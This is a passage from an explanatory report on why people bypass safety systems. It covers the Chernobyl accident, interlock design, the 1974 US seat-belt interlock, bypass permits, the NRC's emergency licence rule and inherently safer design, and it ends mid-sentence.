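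The story came from a Soviet delegation that presented its findings to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna four months after the accident. The delegation placed heavy blame on the staff for breaking operating rules, according to Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986). INSAG, the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, relied on the delegation's evidence for its first report, *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1. The group revised its conclusions in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7. By then it had new evidence, including a 1991 report to the Soviet nuclear regulator by a commission under N. A. Shteynberg.

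### Steam, xenon and the reactivity margin

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, and each split releases heat and more neutrons. At Chernobyl, graphite blocks slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. Water carried off the heat and boiled into steam, which drove the turbines. Operators controlled the reaction with 211 neutron-absorbing rods, lowering the rods to slow the reaction and raising them to speed it up.

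The reactor's cooling water absorbed some neutrons. When more of it turned to steam, less water was left to absorb them, so the reaction sped up and made more steam. Engineers call this effect a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles. At high power, hotter fuel slowed the reaction enough to outweigh this effect. At low power, a small rise in power produced a much larger volume of steam, so the reaction tended to keep speeding up.

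Reactivity is (*k* − 1) ÷ *k*, where *k* is the average number of further splits each split causes. Power is steady when reactivity is zero. About half a per cent of neutrons appear with a delay, which normally gives the controls time to act. If reactivity rises above that half a per cent, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply within a second. According to INSAG-7, losing all the water from the core would have added four to five times that much reactivity.

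The reaction also leads to xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. After a cut in power, xenon accumulates for hours, and the operators have to raise more control rods to keep the reactor running.

The reactivity margin measures how much reactivity the control rods in the core are suppressing. A margin of 15 means that fully raising every rod would add as much reactivity as 15 standard rods control. The plant's rules required the chief engineer's permission to run the reactor with a margin below 26, and an immediate shutdown if the margin fell to 15.

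### A shutdown system that could add power

Pressing the emergency button sent the raised rods down into the core. Most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When one of these rods was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived.

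The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so pushing the water out took about three seconds (1.25 ÷ 0.4). Full insertion took 18 seconds. This mattered little if many rods were already partly inserted. The Shteynberg commission cites calculations in which the rods reduced reactivity strongly with a margin of about 30, but increased it for the first eight seconds with a margin of 7.

Specialists had measured the effect in late 1983, during the start-up of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl's reactor 4. The chief designer informed the other plants and proposed a limit on the number of fully raised rods, but nobody imposed it. The commission found that operators did not know that a low margin could make the emergency shutdown dangerous.

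INSAG did not learn of the fault in Vienna either. Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues (1986) argued in the delegation's written report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences*, that the large number of rods made up for their slow movement.

### The turbine test

If a power station loses its outside electricity supply, its cooling pumps need another source until the diesel generators start. Chernobyl's designers wanted to use a turbine, which keeps spinning and generating for a while after its steam stops. The plant should have tested this before reactor 4 went into operation in 1983 but did not. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, drew up the programme for a test during a planned shutdown in April 1986, after previous attempts had failed because the voltage dropped too quickly. He was in the control room during the test.

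| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators begin to lower the power from its full 3,200 megawatts (MW) of heat |
| 14:00 | They disconnect the emergency cooling; the Kiev grid controller asks for a delay |
| 23:10 | They resume lowering the power |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power suddenly falls to about 30 MW |
| 00:43 | Operators block the trip that acts when both turbines stop |
| 01:03 | Power is steady at 200 MW |
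| 01:23:04 | They cut off the turbine's steam and the test begins |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms signal high and fast-rising power |
| About 01:23:47 | The reactor explodes |

INSAG first attributed the sudden fall in power to operator error but later accepted that the cause was unknown. Xenon was building up, so the operators had to raise more control rods to bring the power back. The planned power was 700 to 1,000 MW, but they stopped at 200 MW.

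During the first 36 seconds of the test, the flow of cooling water fell by 10 to 15% and the automatic controls kept the power steady. The Shteynberg commission found that nothing in that time required the operators or the safety systems to act. The alarms came three seconds after someone pressed the emergency shutdown button.

This timing suggests that the shutdown itself set off the explosion, although INSAG-7 calls it only "probably a decisive contributory factor". The Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for the reactor type, compared 13 possible causes with the recorded data, and only the rods' graphite fitted. The institute that had designed the reactor calculated that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel. The commission rejected that conclusion because such calculations are very sensitive to the starting conditions. In another group's model, varying the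 initial power distribution by up to 20% changed the resulting power from 31 to 64 times the starting power, and the number of fuel assemblies at a critical temperature from 5 to 40.

### Two accounts of the disabled protections

The two INSAG reports differ most on the safety systems that the operators had supposedly switched off.

| Protection | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Blocked in violation of procedure | Blocked with the chief engineer's permission; no effect on the accident |
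| Trip when both turbines stop | Blocked so that the test could be repeated; would have saved the reactor | Blocked as the rules required at low power; might itself have destroyed the reactor |
| Trip on low water in the steam drums | Switched off to keep the test going | Still working, at a lower setting |
| Protection against low steam pressure | Switched off to keep the test going | Setting lowered, as the rules allowed |

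The emergency cooling system feeds water to the core if a large pipe breaks. The test programme included disconnecting it to keep it from starting unnecessarily and sending water into the cooling circuit. The Shteynberg commission is stricter than INSAG and says the disconnection broke a separate instruction to keep the system ready whenever the circuit was hot. But both agree that the disconnection made no difference, because nothing before the explosion would have triggered the system. Afterwards, there were no intact fuel channels left to cool, as Dyatlov pointed out in Nuclear Engineering International in 1991.

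The most important correction concerns the two-turbine trip. One turbine was already off, so stopping the other for the test would normally have triggered this trip and shut down the reactor. In 1986, INSAG wrote that the trip "would have saved the reactor". But it would have inserted the same rods as the emergency button, and with so many of them fully raised, it might well have caused the same explosion when the test began. Dyatlov thought the reactor would simply have exploded 36 seconds earlier. The Shteynberg commission suspected that from about 00:30, any emergency shutdown would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this.

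The rules required operators to block this trip when the turbine was producing less than 100 MW of electricity. They blocked it about forty minutes before the test, not at the last moment as INSAG-1 had reported. INSAG-1 was still right that the test should have begun with a shutdown. A shutdown would probably have been safe at a higher power and with more rods in the core.

A low water level in the steam drums, which separate steam from water, could trip the reactor. The trip could be set at 600 or 1,100 millimetres below the normal level. At low power, the operators should have switched to the 600-millimetre setting, which would have acted sooner, but they left it at 1,100. This was a technical violation, but the trip still worked. The protection against low steam pressure stopped the turbine and did not shut down the reactor.

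The designers relied on operators to change the water-level setting with a key because they wanted to avoid unwanted shutdowns. During a partial power reduction, the level could briefly fall past the higher mark, and an automatic change of setting would then have shut the reactor down completely. The commission considered an automatic solution feasible and saw this as one of several cases where designers had put continued operation ahead of safety.

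The operators had not disabled the trips that responded to the reactor's power and to how fast it was rising. Those trips activated within seconds after the emergency button was pressed, but the control rods were already moving.

None of the protections blocked or altered at Chernobyl is known to have made a difference, so the accident is a poor example of people destroying a plant by bypassing its safeguards. It is better evidence of how easily investigators can blame an accident on a bypass. When they find a blocked trip, they may assume that it would have worked, as INSAG did in 1986. The same assumption could inflate estimates of how many accidents bypassing causes, such as the German estimate of a quarter of machine accidents.

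### What INSAG still criticised

INSAG still considered some of the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", even though several of those actions had broken no rule.

INSAG criticised the operators for leaving the emergency cooling disconnected. The chief engineer had permitted this for the test, but when the grid controller postponed the test, nobody reconnected the system. It stayed off for more than eleven hours, about nine of them at half power. INSAG accepted that this did not affect the explosion but thought it showed that the plant took disabling protections too lightly. Operators could disable some safety systems by connecting wires between accessible terminals, and the procedures allowed this in some circumstances.

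A more serious criticism concerns the reactivity margin. INSAG-1 stated that an operator obtained a printout just before the test showing that too many rods were out, and went ahead anyway. The Shteynberg commission found that the operators never had this result. The plant's computer saved the reactor's data at 01:22:30, and specialists at another power station used the recording after the accident to calculate a margin of 8, about half the minimum.

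The computer was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin. A low margin set off no alarm in the control room and did not automatically shut down the reactor. INSAG thinks the operators probably did not know the value during the critical part of the test, though they probably knew it was falling. If so, running with a margin below 15 was closer to a mistake than to a violation.

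The operators' conduct the previous morning is harder to excuse. They kept the reactor running for hours although the computer reported a margin of 13.2, and the commission assumes they did so deliberately. Dyatlov replies that the computer had left out 12 partly inserted rods, so the real margin was at least 15. The control engineer's log does record that omission.

The operators also thought the margin was there to help them keep the power evenly spread through a very large core. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. A rule to shut down at 15 was also dangerous if they discovered the breach late, because obeying it with a margin of 8 would have meant pressing the button that probably destroyed the reactor.

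INSAG most strongly criticized the decision to change the test on the spot. When the operators could not get back to 700 MW, they went ahead at 200 MW, with the reactor in a very different condition from the one they had planned for. No rule forbade running at that power, but INSAG argues that they should have stopped and had the change evaluated before continuing. This criticism holds even if the operators could not have known about the fault in the rods, because an unexpected loss of power was reason enough to stop and reconsider.

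### The pressure to finish

Valery Legasov, who headed the Soviet delegation, told the Vienna meeting that the operators had felt extreme pressure to complete the experiment that night. He said that if they missed this chance, they would have to wait a year for another. INSAG-1 likewise refers to "an urge to conduct the test" and to overconfidence after years of successful operation.

Legasov's explanation is plausible. The plant had scheduled the test for a maintenance shutdown, earlier attempts had failed, and the grid controller had delayed this one by nine hours. But he was describing other people's feelings, and the delegation he spoke for had got much else wrong.

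Even if he was right, the pressure does not explain the blocked protections very well. Before the delay began, the emergency cooling was already on the list of systems to disconnect, and the rules required the operators to block the two-turbine trip. Pressure better explains what they did after the power fell at 00:28, when they could have shut down the reactor but instead raised more rods and carried on. If a desire to finish contributed to the accident, it probably did so through that decision.

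Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, denies that the operators were forced to settle for 200 MW and says he chose that level because it was enough for the test. He had written 700 MW into the programme only because he expected to check the main safety valves first, which needs a lot of steam. This answers the charge that he ignored a safety limit, but not INSAG's complaint about changing the plan, and on his account the change was more of a free choice.

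According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed*, Legasov also criticised the designers, calling their failure to foresee such a combination of errors and deliberate violations "a tremendous psychological mistake". The modern standard similarly treats a foreseeable bypass as partly the designer's responsibility. But the designers had also made a more basic mistake by building a shutdown system that could fail when operators used it as intended.

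### Dyatlov's dissent

Dyatlov received a radiation dose of about 600 rem, which is often fatal, in the accident and later spent almost four years in prison. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, and in 1991 he called it the "sole reason" for the accident. The Shteynberg commission nevertheless supports him on several points of fact, including that there was no minimum power level and that blocking the two-turbine trip was permitted.

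Dyatlov says the operator pressed the emergency button calmly, because the test was ending and the plan was to shut down the reactor. INSAG-1 describes the shutdown as a late response to rising power. The commission could not establish why the operator pressed the button, but the recordings fit Dyatlov's account better, since they show no alarm beforehand.

He also disputes how much the low margin mattered. Drawing on a 1993 article in a Soviet-era journal, *Atomnaya Energiya*, he reckons that a change of 25 rods in the margin alters the steam effect by 0.5 percentage points of reactivity. The operators were 7 rods below the minimum, so their breach added

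7 × (0.5 ÷ 25) = 0.14 percentage points.

The steam effect was already 2.5 to 3%, so the operators caused only about a twentieth of it. This is a good argument against the charge that they had made the reactor unstable. But a low margin also meant that more rods were fully raised, which made the graphite effect worse and meant the absorbing parts of the rods entered the core later. INSAG-7 says the rods' position would have compromised the emergency shutdown even if their design had been sound.

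Dyatlov also rejects INSAG's claim that water was boiling near the bottom of the core before the test. He calculates that boiling began near the top, and the commission likewise places the steam in the upper part of the core. This disagreement does not affect the question of bypassing.

The accident needed both a dangerous reactor and a series of decisions that left nearly all its rods raised at low power, so "sole reason" is still too strong. But the commission points out that an ordinary sequence of events could have led to a similar state. If an automatic power reduction had occurred at full power with a permitted margin of 26, the margin could have dropped below 15 within about an hour. Any attempt to shut down might then have had the same result, even if the operators had bypassed nothing.

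### What changed in the reactors

After the accident, the Soviet authorities had 80 to 90 fixed absorbers installed in the core of each of the other reactors of this type and raised the proportion of uranium-235 in the fuel from 2% to 2.4%. Both measures made the reaction less sensitive to steam. Dyatlov puts the steam effect after the changes at 0.8 times the share of delayed neutrons, down from about five times. The changes reduce the hazard itself, so they help regardless of what the operators do.

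According to the Shteynberg commission, the steam effect had been so large because the designers wanted to get more energy out of each load of fuel. Managers still had a financial reason to do this with the richer fuel, but INSAG warned that running each load for longer would reduce the safety benefit.

New control rods no longer left a column of water at the bottom of the core. They took 12 seconds to insert instead of 18, and a separate set of 24 fast rods could act in less than 2.5 seconds. These changes removed the hazard in the shutdown system but did not address operators' reasons for blocking a trip.

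The plants also put a display of the reactivity margin in the control room, and a new rule called for recalculating it every 5 minutes instead of every 15. This made the limit easier to comply with, because operators no longer had to choose between waiting for a figure and carrying on without one, but it did not relieve any pressure to finish a test. The plants also raised the normal margin to between 43 and 48 rods and the minimum to 30. Dyatlov objected that operators still had only about 15 rods to work with.

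Other measures only restrict what operators can do. A new rule forbids steady operation below 700 MW. Another forbids bypassing the emergency protection while the reactor is producing power, and bypassing it requires two keys.

None of the changes listed in INSAG-7 addressed the reason Legasov gave for the operators' hurry. The commission thought the plant should have tested the turbine before the reactor went into service, which would have removed the need to fit the test into a maintenance shutdown. The two-key system can stop one person from blocking a protection on impulse. But on the night of the accident, the plant's rules required the operators to block the two-turbine trip, so a second keyholder would have had no reason to refuse.

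## Making bypasses harder, and allowing them by permit

Plants with Chernobyl-type reactors now require two keys to bypass the emergency protection, but the second key doesn't change an operator's reasons for wanting a bypass. Many factory measures likewise make a bypass slower or riskier for the person who tries it, while the jam still takes four minutes to clear with the guard working. A permit system doesn't remove the reason either, but it lets people bypass the safeguard openly and with other protection in place.

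### Coded switches, hidden switches and self-checks

ISO's list of things people use to bypass interlocks includes tape, wire, coins, spare actuators and tools already needed for the machine. The barriers in its interlock standard are ways to make these items useless for that purpose.

A coded switch responds only to a matching actuator. ISO calls the coding low if there are up to nine variations, medium if there are 10 to 1,000, and high above that. An actuator from another machine may well fit if there are only nine variations, but with several thousand, the only match in the building is probably the one on the door.

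To stop people from taking the actuator off, designers can weld or glue it in place. They can also put the switch where the operator can't see or reach it. According to Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a guide from a maker of safety switches, permanent fixing is enough for a highly coded switch. A switch with a lower level of coding must also be hidden or out of reach, or the control system must check the actuator's identity. However, a permanently fixed part takes longer to replace when it breaks.

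The control system can also check for signals that make no sense. If an operator has to open a door to load every part, and the machine has made fifty parts without the switch reporting an open door, somebody has probably disabled the switch. If normal work doesn't involve opening the door regularly, the machine can require the operator to open and shut it at intervals. SHP lists this cyclic testing among the standard's suggestions. It finds broken switches as well as bypassed ones, but it adds another interruption to the work.

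The standard used to give these barriers more prominence. ISO (2013) titled the relevant clause "Design to minimize defeat possibilities", but the current edition puts motivation first and calls the barriers "additional measures".

### How quickly a bypass pays for itself

In the German cases, making a bypass took 12 minutes on average. On the imaginary machine that jams twelve times a shift, the bypass saves three minutes per jam, so the operator recovers the 12 minutes after four jams. If better barriers raised the time needed to three hours, the operator would recover it after 60 jams, or five shifts. If three shifts a day shared the machine and the bypass, they would recover it in less than two days.

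The same barrier works much better when the bypass would save little time. Someone who would save ten minutes once a month would need a year and a half to recover three hours spent defeating the switch, and will probably leave it alone.

A strong barrier may also make the remaining bypasses last longer. A fitter who can disable a switch in a minute loses little time by restoring it after each jam, but one who needs three hours has a good reason to leave it disabled. This is an inference from the time involved, not a measured effect, but the German workers often left a safeguard bypassed even when it was easy to restore.

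Barriers to bypassing are weakest when the operator can't do the task with the safeguard working, as with polishing on the CNC lathe. Bypassing the safeguard then gets the part finished, which the supervisor and the customer want too. A hidden switch may stop one operator with a screwdriver, but it is unlikely to stop a maintenance department that has the machine's drawings and an order to get the job done.

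### Supervision and discipline

Supervision adds a chance of getting caught, and discipline adds a cost if that happens. For brief bypasses the chance is very small, since an inspector who visits once a week at a random moment catches a weekly ten-minute bypass only about one time in 240. If the bypass saves the operator twenty minutes, the penalty outweighs the gain only if it costs more than

20 × 240 = 4,800 minutes,

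or two working weeks. If the inspector comes once a year, the figure is about two years. People don't calculate like this, and many would dislike a reprimand far more than its cost in money. Still, the arithmetic favours raising the chance of detection, for instance by reading the machine's own records, over raising the penalty.

Verschuur, Hudson and Parker's study of North Sea operators gave little weight to fear of punishment. American experience with seat belts gives more reason to think penalties can work. *Buckling Up* (2004), a Transportation Research Board review for the US National Academies, describes early publicity campaigns as largely ineffective and credits most of the 1990s increase in belt use to stronger laws and well-publicised enforcement. In states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, 80% of people wore one, compared with 69% elsewhere. Belt use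 was also about 6 percentage points higher in states where a violation cost at least $30. Drivers in states with strict laws may already have been more willing to wear belts, but in North Carolina injuries fell more when police issued citations than when they gave warnings.

Enforcement suits seat belts unusually well because police can see whether a driver is wearing one, buckling up takes a few seconds, and the car drives just as well afterwards. A bridged interlock switch inside a cabinet is much harder to see, and the operator may lose half an hour a shift by restoring it. An operator who expects punishment also has less reason to tell anyone that the guard makes the job impossible.

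### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

The United States once tried to enforce seat belt use with an interlock. From August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required one on all new cars, as an interim measure until airbags and similar devices were ready.

Most cars from 1972 and 1973 had only a warning light and a buzzer. Many drivers silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt permanently buckled behind them or tying a knot in it. The new system therefore checked the order of events. The starter motor would not turn until each occupied front seat's belt had been pulled out or buckled after a sensor detected somebody in the seat. The driver had to repeat the sequence at every start.

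NHTSA introduced the seat-belt interlock with very little testing. The Transportation Research Board found only one earlier study for the agency, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock, about 50% with a buzzer, and 23% with neither. The difference between the interlock and the buzzer was not statistically significant. About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

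Robertson got a clearer result when he studied belt use in private cars. He and Haddon had found in 1972 that the buzzer made no significant difference. In 1975 he reported on drivers at 138 sites in and around six American cities. In 1974 cars with the interlock, 59% of drivers wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with a buzzer. In 1972 cars, the figure was 25% with a buzzer and 23% without.

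The share wearing both lap and shoulder belts rose even more, from 7% to 48%, but this comparison overstates the interlock's effect. The 1974 cars also had a new one-piece belt, so anyone who buckled the lap part normally had the shoulder part on as well. The figures for wearing any belt are a fairer measure, though the new design may have raised those too.

### How owners got round it

The gains shrank quickly. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) reports observations in 19 American cities, and *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) continues them until June 1975. The table shows the share of drivers and front passengers wearing at least a lap belt.

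| Cars | February 1974 | June 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 models (interlock) | 76% | 43% |
| 1973 models (buzzer) | 27% | 20% |
| Difference | 49 points | 23 points |

In telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars, 33% said that someone had disabled the seat-belt interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% said they sometimes or usually fooled it, for example by buckling the belt behind their back. The other 54% reported neither.

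About 23% of drivers had a working interlock and wanted to disable it. Of these, 89% had never got around to it and only 5% found it too complicated. Technical difficulty was therefore stopping about 1% of all drivers.

Drivers who used their cars more had more to gain from disabling the interlock, and more of them did. The share was 28% among people who drove under 10,000 miles a year and 43% among those who drove 20,000 or more. It also rose with length of ownership, from 30% in the first six months to 40% after 15 to 18 months.

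Their reasons resemble those of machine operators. About a quarter of those who had bypassed the system named inconvenience, about a quarter named discomfort, and slightly fewer named short drives. About one in eight wanted to start the engine for some purpose other than driving off, such as warming it up or moving the car in the driveway. Some also had the equivalent of nuisance trips. Among all drivers, 19% had experienced a malfunction, and 9% had found that the car wouldn't start even with the belt fastened.

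Westefeld and Phillips concluded that more comfortable belts should increase use. Among drivers with no complaints about comfort, 72% wore both belts, compared with 7% of those with the most complaints. This gap overstates the effect of comfort, because two of the five complaints on their scale were that discomfort had led the driver to bypass the interlock or to wear the shoulder belt wrongly. Drivers who gave those answers were bound to count as poor belt users.

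### Why Congress ended the requirement

Fifty-nine per cent of the drivers viewed the seat-belt interlock unfavourably and 36% favourably. Even among people who usually wore both belts, 41% disliked it. Many drivers resented being forced to buckle up, and some wrote to their representatives. Congress responded with the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, which stopped NHTSA from requiring an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

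NHTSA then settled for a light and buzzer lasting four to eight seconds. In a test on rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of those without it.

The change in the law allowed an unplanned comparison, because carmakers briefly sold 1975 models with the starter interlock disconnected but the continuous buzzer and the check on the order of events still working. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed owners an average of about eight to eleven months after purchase.

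| System when delivered | Still intact | Drivers who said they wore a belt |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 52% | 50% |
| Continuous buzzer, no interlock | 80% | 70% |
| Buzzer for 4 to 8 seconds | 96% | 33% |
| No warning system | n/a | 24% |

The continuous buzzer annoyed drivers without stopping the car, and they left it connected more often. Drivers with this system also had the highest belt use. Observers of some of the same drivers on the road had seen a similar gap, with 65% belted in cars delivered with the continuous buzzer and 50% in those delivered with the interlock. The systems were not assigned at random, and the buyers may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests that blocking the starter added little to belt use, or even reduced it by giving owners a stronger reason to disconnect everything.

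### Did the interlock fail?

After seventeen months, belt use in 1974 cars was still more than double that in 1973 cars, even though many of the interlocks had been disabled. Automotive Fleet reports a later federal survey in which 29.2% of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 21.1% in 1976 models. A safety measure that half the owners evade can still protect many of the others. Congress ended the requirement while the interlock was still having an effect, though people often remember it as a failure.

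The Transportation Research Board blames both the device and its hasty introduction, when the public was unprepared, belts were still awkward, and no state required people to wear them. Most people now buckle up without an interlock. A 2012 law lets carmakers use belt interlocks to meet some safety standards, and General Motors offered one on 2015 fleet cars that kept the gear lever in "park", according to Automotive Fleet's *Study finds gearshift interlocks bolster seat belt use*.

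The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested a gearshift interlock on drivers who thought they were comparing two versions of a car. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that drivers who switched to the interlock after a week went from wearing a belt for 85% of their travel to 89%. Among those who kept an ordinary reminder, the figure fell from 77% to 69%. But Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Seat belt reminders as effective as interlocks* (2019) reports that in a later IIHS study, persistent reminders worked as well as an interlock that limited the car to 15 miles an hour. The participants drove borrowed cars, which people are less likely to tamper with than their own, so neither study shows how many owners would disable an interlock within a year.

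### A bypass by permit, step by step

Some safeguards have to be bypassed temporarily. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists reasons such as starting up a process, testing or repairing a safeguard, or running with a failed instrument. AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) publishes the same advice as a booklet.

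In an invented example, a storage tank has a trip that closes the inlet valve when the liquid gets too high. The level sensor has become unreliable, and a technician needs to replace it while the tank stays in use. Under the guidance, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. The technician states the reason for the bypass. If a second sensor could work the trip alone, or the repair could wait for a shutdown, there would be no need for one.
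2. Someone who understands the process works out what could go wrong without the trip, in this case an overflow. They should be cautious about issuing a permit while the plant is unstable, and should avoid combining the bypass with an unusual change in the process. They also check that the label on the sensor matches the permit.
3. They arrange substitute protection, which the guidance calls a compensating measure. A worker might watch a separate gauge, with clear instructions to close the valve by hand at a certain level. Somebody first checks that the gauge and the valve work.
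4. The permit sets a time limit. Locks or passwords keep anyone from using the bypass without permission.
5. The technician, the worker at the gauge and the control room stay in contact. If the shift changes, the new crew has to learn that the trip is off and who is watching the level.
6. The technician reconnects the trip, tests that it closes the valve, and closes the permit.

The third step is the hardest to do well. If the trip fails one time in 100 when needed and the person at the gauge fails one time in 10, an overflow is ten times as likely while the bypass lasts. A better measure would be to start with the tank so low that the pump can't fill it before the permit runs out, because that doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

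CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* recommends rechecking any permit that runs for many hours, because conditions around the job may have changed. It also suggests letting the control system handle routine bypasses at start-up. For example, a trip that stops a pump when the flow is low would otherwise stop it at every start-up. The control system can suspend the trip under set conditions and restore it after a fixed time, so nobody has to remember to restore it.

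### Breaking a nuclear licence in an emergency

An emergency may not leave time to get a permit. Until the 1980s, American nuclear plants had no lawful way to depart from their licences, even to prevent harm. NRC (1982), a proposal by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change this, gives an example from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators needed to shut off tanks of pressurised water to keep nitrogen in the tanks from entering the reactor core. The plant's technical specifications, the detailed operating limits in its licence, prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the situation.

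The resulting rule is 10 CFR 50.54(x). In its current wording in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence in an emergency if

- the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and
- no action within the licence that would protect people adequately or equally well is "immediately apparent".

A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the action beforehand. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* has nearly the same exception for plants licensed under newer rules.

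These conditions exclude the usual motives for a bypass, such as saving time or finishing a test. In 1982 the commission expected plants to use the exception rarely. It planned to review each case afterwards and punish a departure only if the action had been unreasonable in the circumstances. It decided against requiring approval from its own staff, partly because this would shift responsibility away from the plant and partly because its staff on site might not be qualified to judge.

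One commissioner, Gilinsky, wanted a senior operator to decide whether to break a limit, because ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on the reasons behind the technical specifications. But according to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a proposed clarification, the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available, and they need not hold an operator's licence or get the agreement of someone who does. A manager could therefore have the authority to break a limit without the training that Gilinsky thought necessary. At Sterigenics, the maintenance supervisor similarly had the authority but lacked the necessary training when he let technicians skip the flushing.

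The emergency rule doesn't cover cases where obeying the licence would only cause an unnecessary shutdown. In some of these cases, the NRC can agree not to enforce a requirement for a time, as its *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains. This resembles an ordinary permit because the plant asks first.

### When permits become routine

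The main danger of permits is that signing them becomes a habit. AIChE warns that time pressure can lead the people who authorise work to adopt a "seems OK to proceed" mindset. They are then in much the same position as the developers who approved dangerous commands after a long series of harmless ones. Renewing a permit every week can also make a temporary bypass permanent.

Slow, demanding permits are impractical for frequent jobs. If a permit took ten minutes, the operator with twelve jams a shift would spend two hours on paperwork to save 36 minutes, so he would either clear the jams with the guard working or bypass it without asking. A single permit for the whole shift would reduce the paperwork, but the guard would be off throughout. Permits suit rare jobs such as replacing a sensor, where a careful check takes little time compared with the work.

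For frequent jobs, a permit is most useful for the record it leaves. If the operators at Bayer CropScience had needed a permit each time they bypassed the temperature interlock, the engineers would have had many forms pointing to the heater. Such records help only if somebody reads them, and West Coast Railways did not routinely analyse even the recordings it already had.

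## Designs that remove the reason to bypass

Coded switches and permits don't remove the operator's reason for bypassing an interlock. Under ISO's interlock standard, designers should address that reason first and use barriers only if some of it remains. A flow chart from Pilz shows the steps in order.

1. The designer takes basic measures, such as choosing a suitable interlock and fastening the switch and actuator so that they can't work loose.
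2. The designer asks whether anyone would gain from a bypass, using the matrix of tasks and operating modes. If nobody would, the work ends here.
3. If somebody would, the designer tries to remove or reduce the gain by changing the machine or adding another operating mode.
4. Where that isn't possible, the designer makes the bypass harder, for instance with a hidden switch.

The chart follows the 2013 edition, but the current edition's headings are in the same order. The third step is the hardest, because the right change depends on the machine. A designer may be able to remove the hazard, or the fault that brings people near it. The designer could also provide a mode for the awkward task, protect people without any effort on their part, or build a machine that can't work without its safeguard.

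### Removing the hazard or the fault

CEP (2012), a chemical engineering magazine, traces inherently safer design to "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", a 1977 lecture by Trevor Kletz of the British chemical company ICI. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz explains that engineers usually identify a hazard and then add equipment to control it. He would rather they use less of the dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, keep it in a less dangerous form, or eliminate the dangerous operation.

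One of his examples is from the early days of the Solvay process for making sodium carbonate. Until the 1870s, workers charged a distillation column by opening a manhole at the top and tipping in solid lime, and ammonia vapour could escape while it was open. Ludwig Mond, a founder of the chemical firm Brunner Mond, suggested pumping in a mixture of lime and water instead. An interlock on the manhole would have made the workers wait at every charge, giving them a reason to bypass it. With Mond's method, they didn't need to open the manhole.

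The best-known case is Bhopal, where the plant stored methyl isocyanate but could have used it as fast as it was produced. If it had, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank, according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*. Kletz reports that many companies drastically reduced their stocks after the disaster, though Bayer's plant in West Virginia still had a tank of methyl isocyanate in 2008.

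Designers often can't remove the hazard from a factory machine because it is the part that does the work, such as a saw blade. They may still be able to remove the fault that makes people approach it. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes one company where workers bypassed the interlock on a conveyor's enclosure to clear jams, but not for weekly cleaning or preventive maintenance. If the conveyor rarely jammed, they would have little reason to bypass the interlock.

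The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires manufacturers to limit the need for operator intervention and take all necessary steps to keep moving parts from jamming. If jams remain likely, manufacturers should, where appropriate, supply devices and tools for clearing them safely.

Removing one hazard can introduce another. Kletz describes Higee, a compact rotating machine that does the work of a distillation column with less liquid but more moving parts. If a plant keeps no stock of an intermediate chemical, the stage that uses it has to stop whenever the stage that makes it stops, which may put more pressure on operators to keep the earlier stage running.

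Fire insulation works without anyone switching it on, but Kletz points out that it can fall off, or maintenance workers may remove it and not put it back. He prefers a material that doesn't burn, where one exists.

### A mode for the awkward task

Some tasks, such as setting a tool, require a person to work close to moving parts. For these, the designer can add an operating mode in which the machine moves with the guard open, but slowly and only while the operator holds a control. This control is often an enabling device, a three-position switch that lets the machine move only while the operator holds it in the middle position. The machine stops if the operator lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either.

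The low speed gives the operator time to react. Suppose part of a machine moves at one metre a second in automatic running. If the operator takes half a second to release the switch and the machine takes another tenth of a second to stop, the part travels up to 60 centimetres. Haghighi and colleagues suggest, as an example, reducing the speed to a quarter, at which the part would travel at most 15 centimetres.

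Under the European Union's Regulation, selecting a mode that allows work with an open guard must do four things at once:

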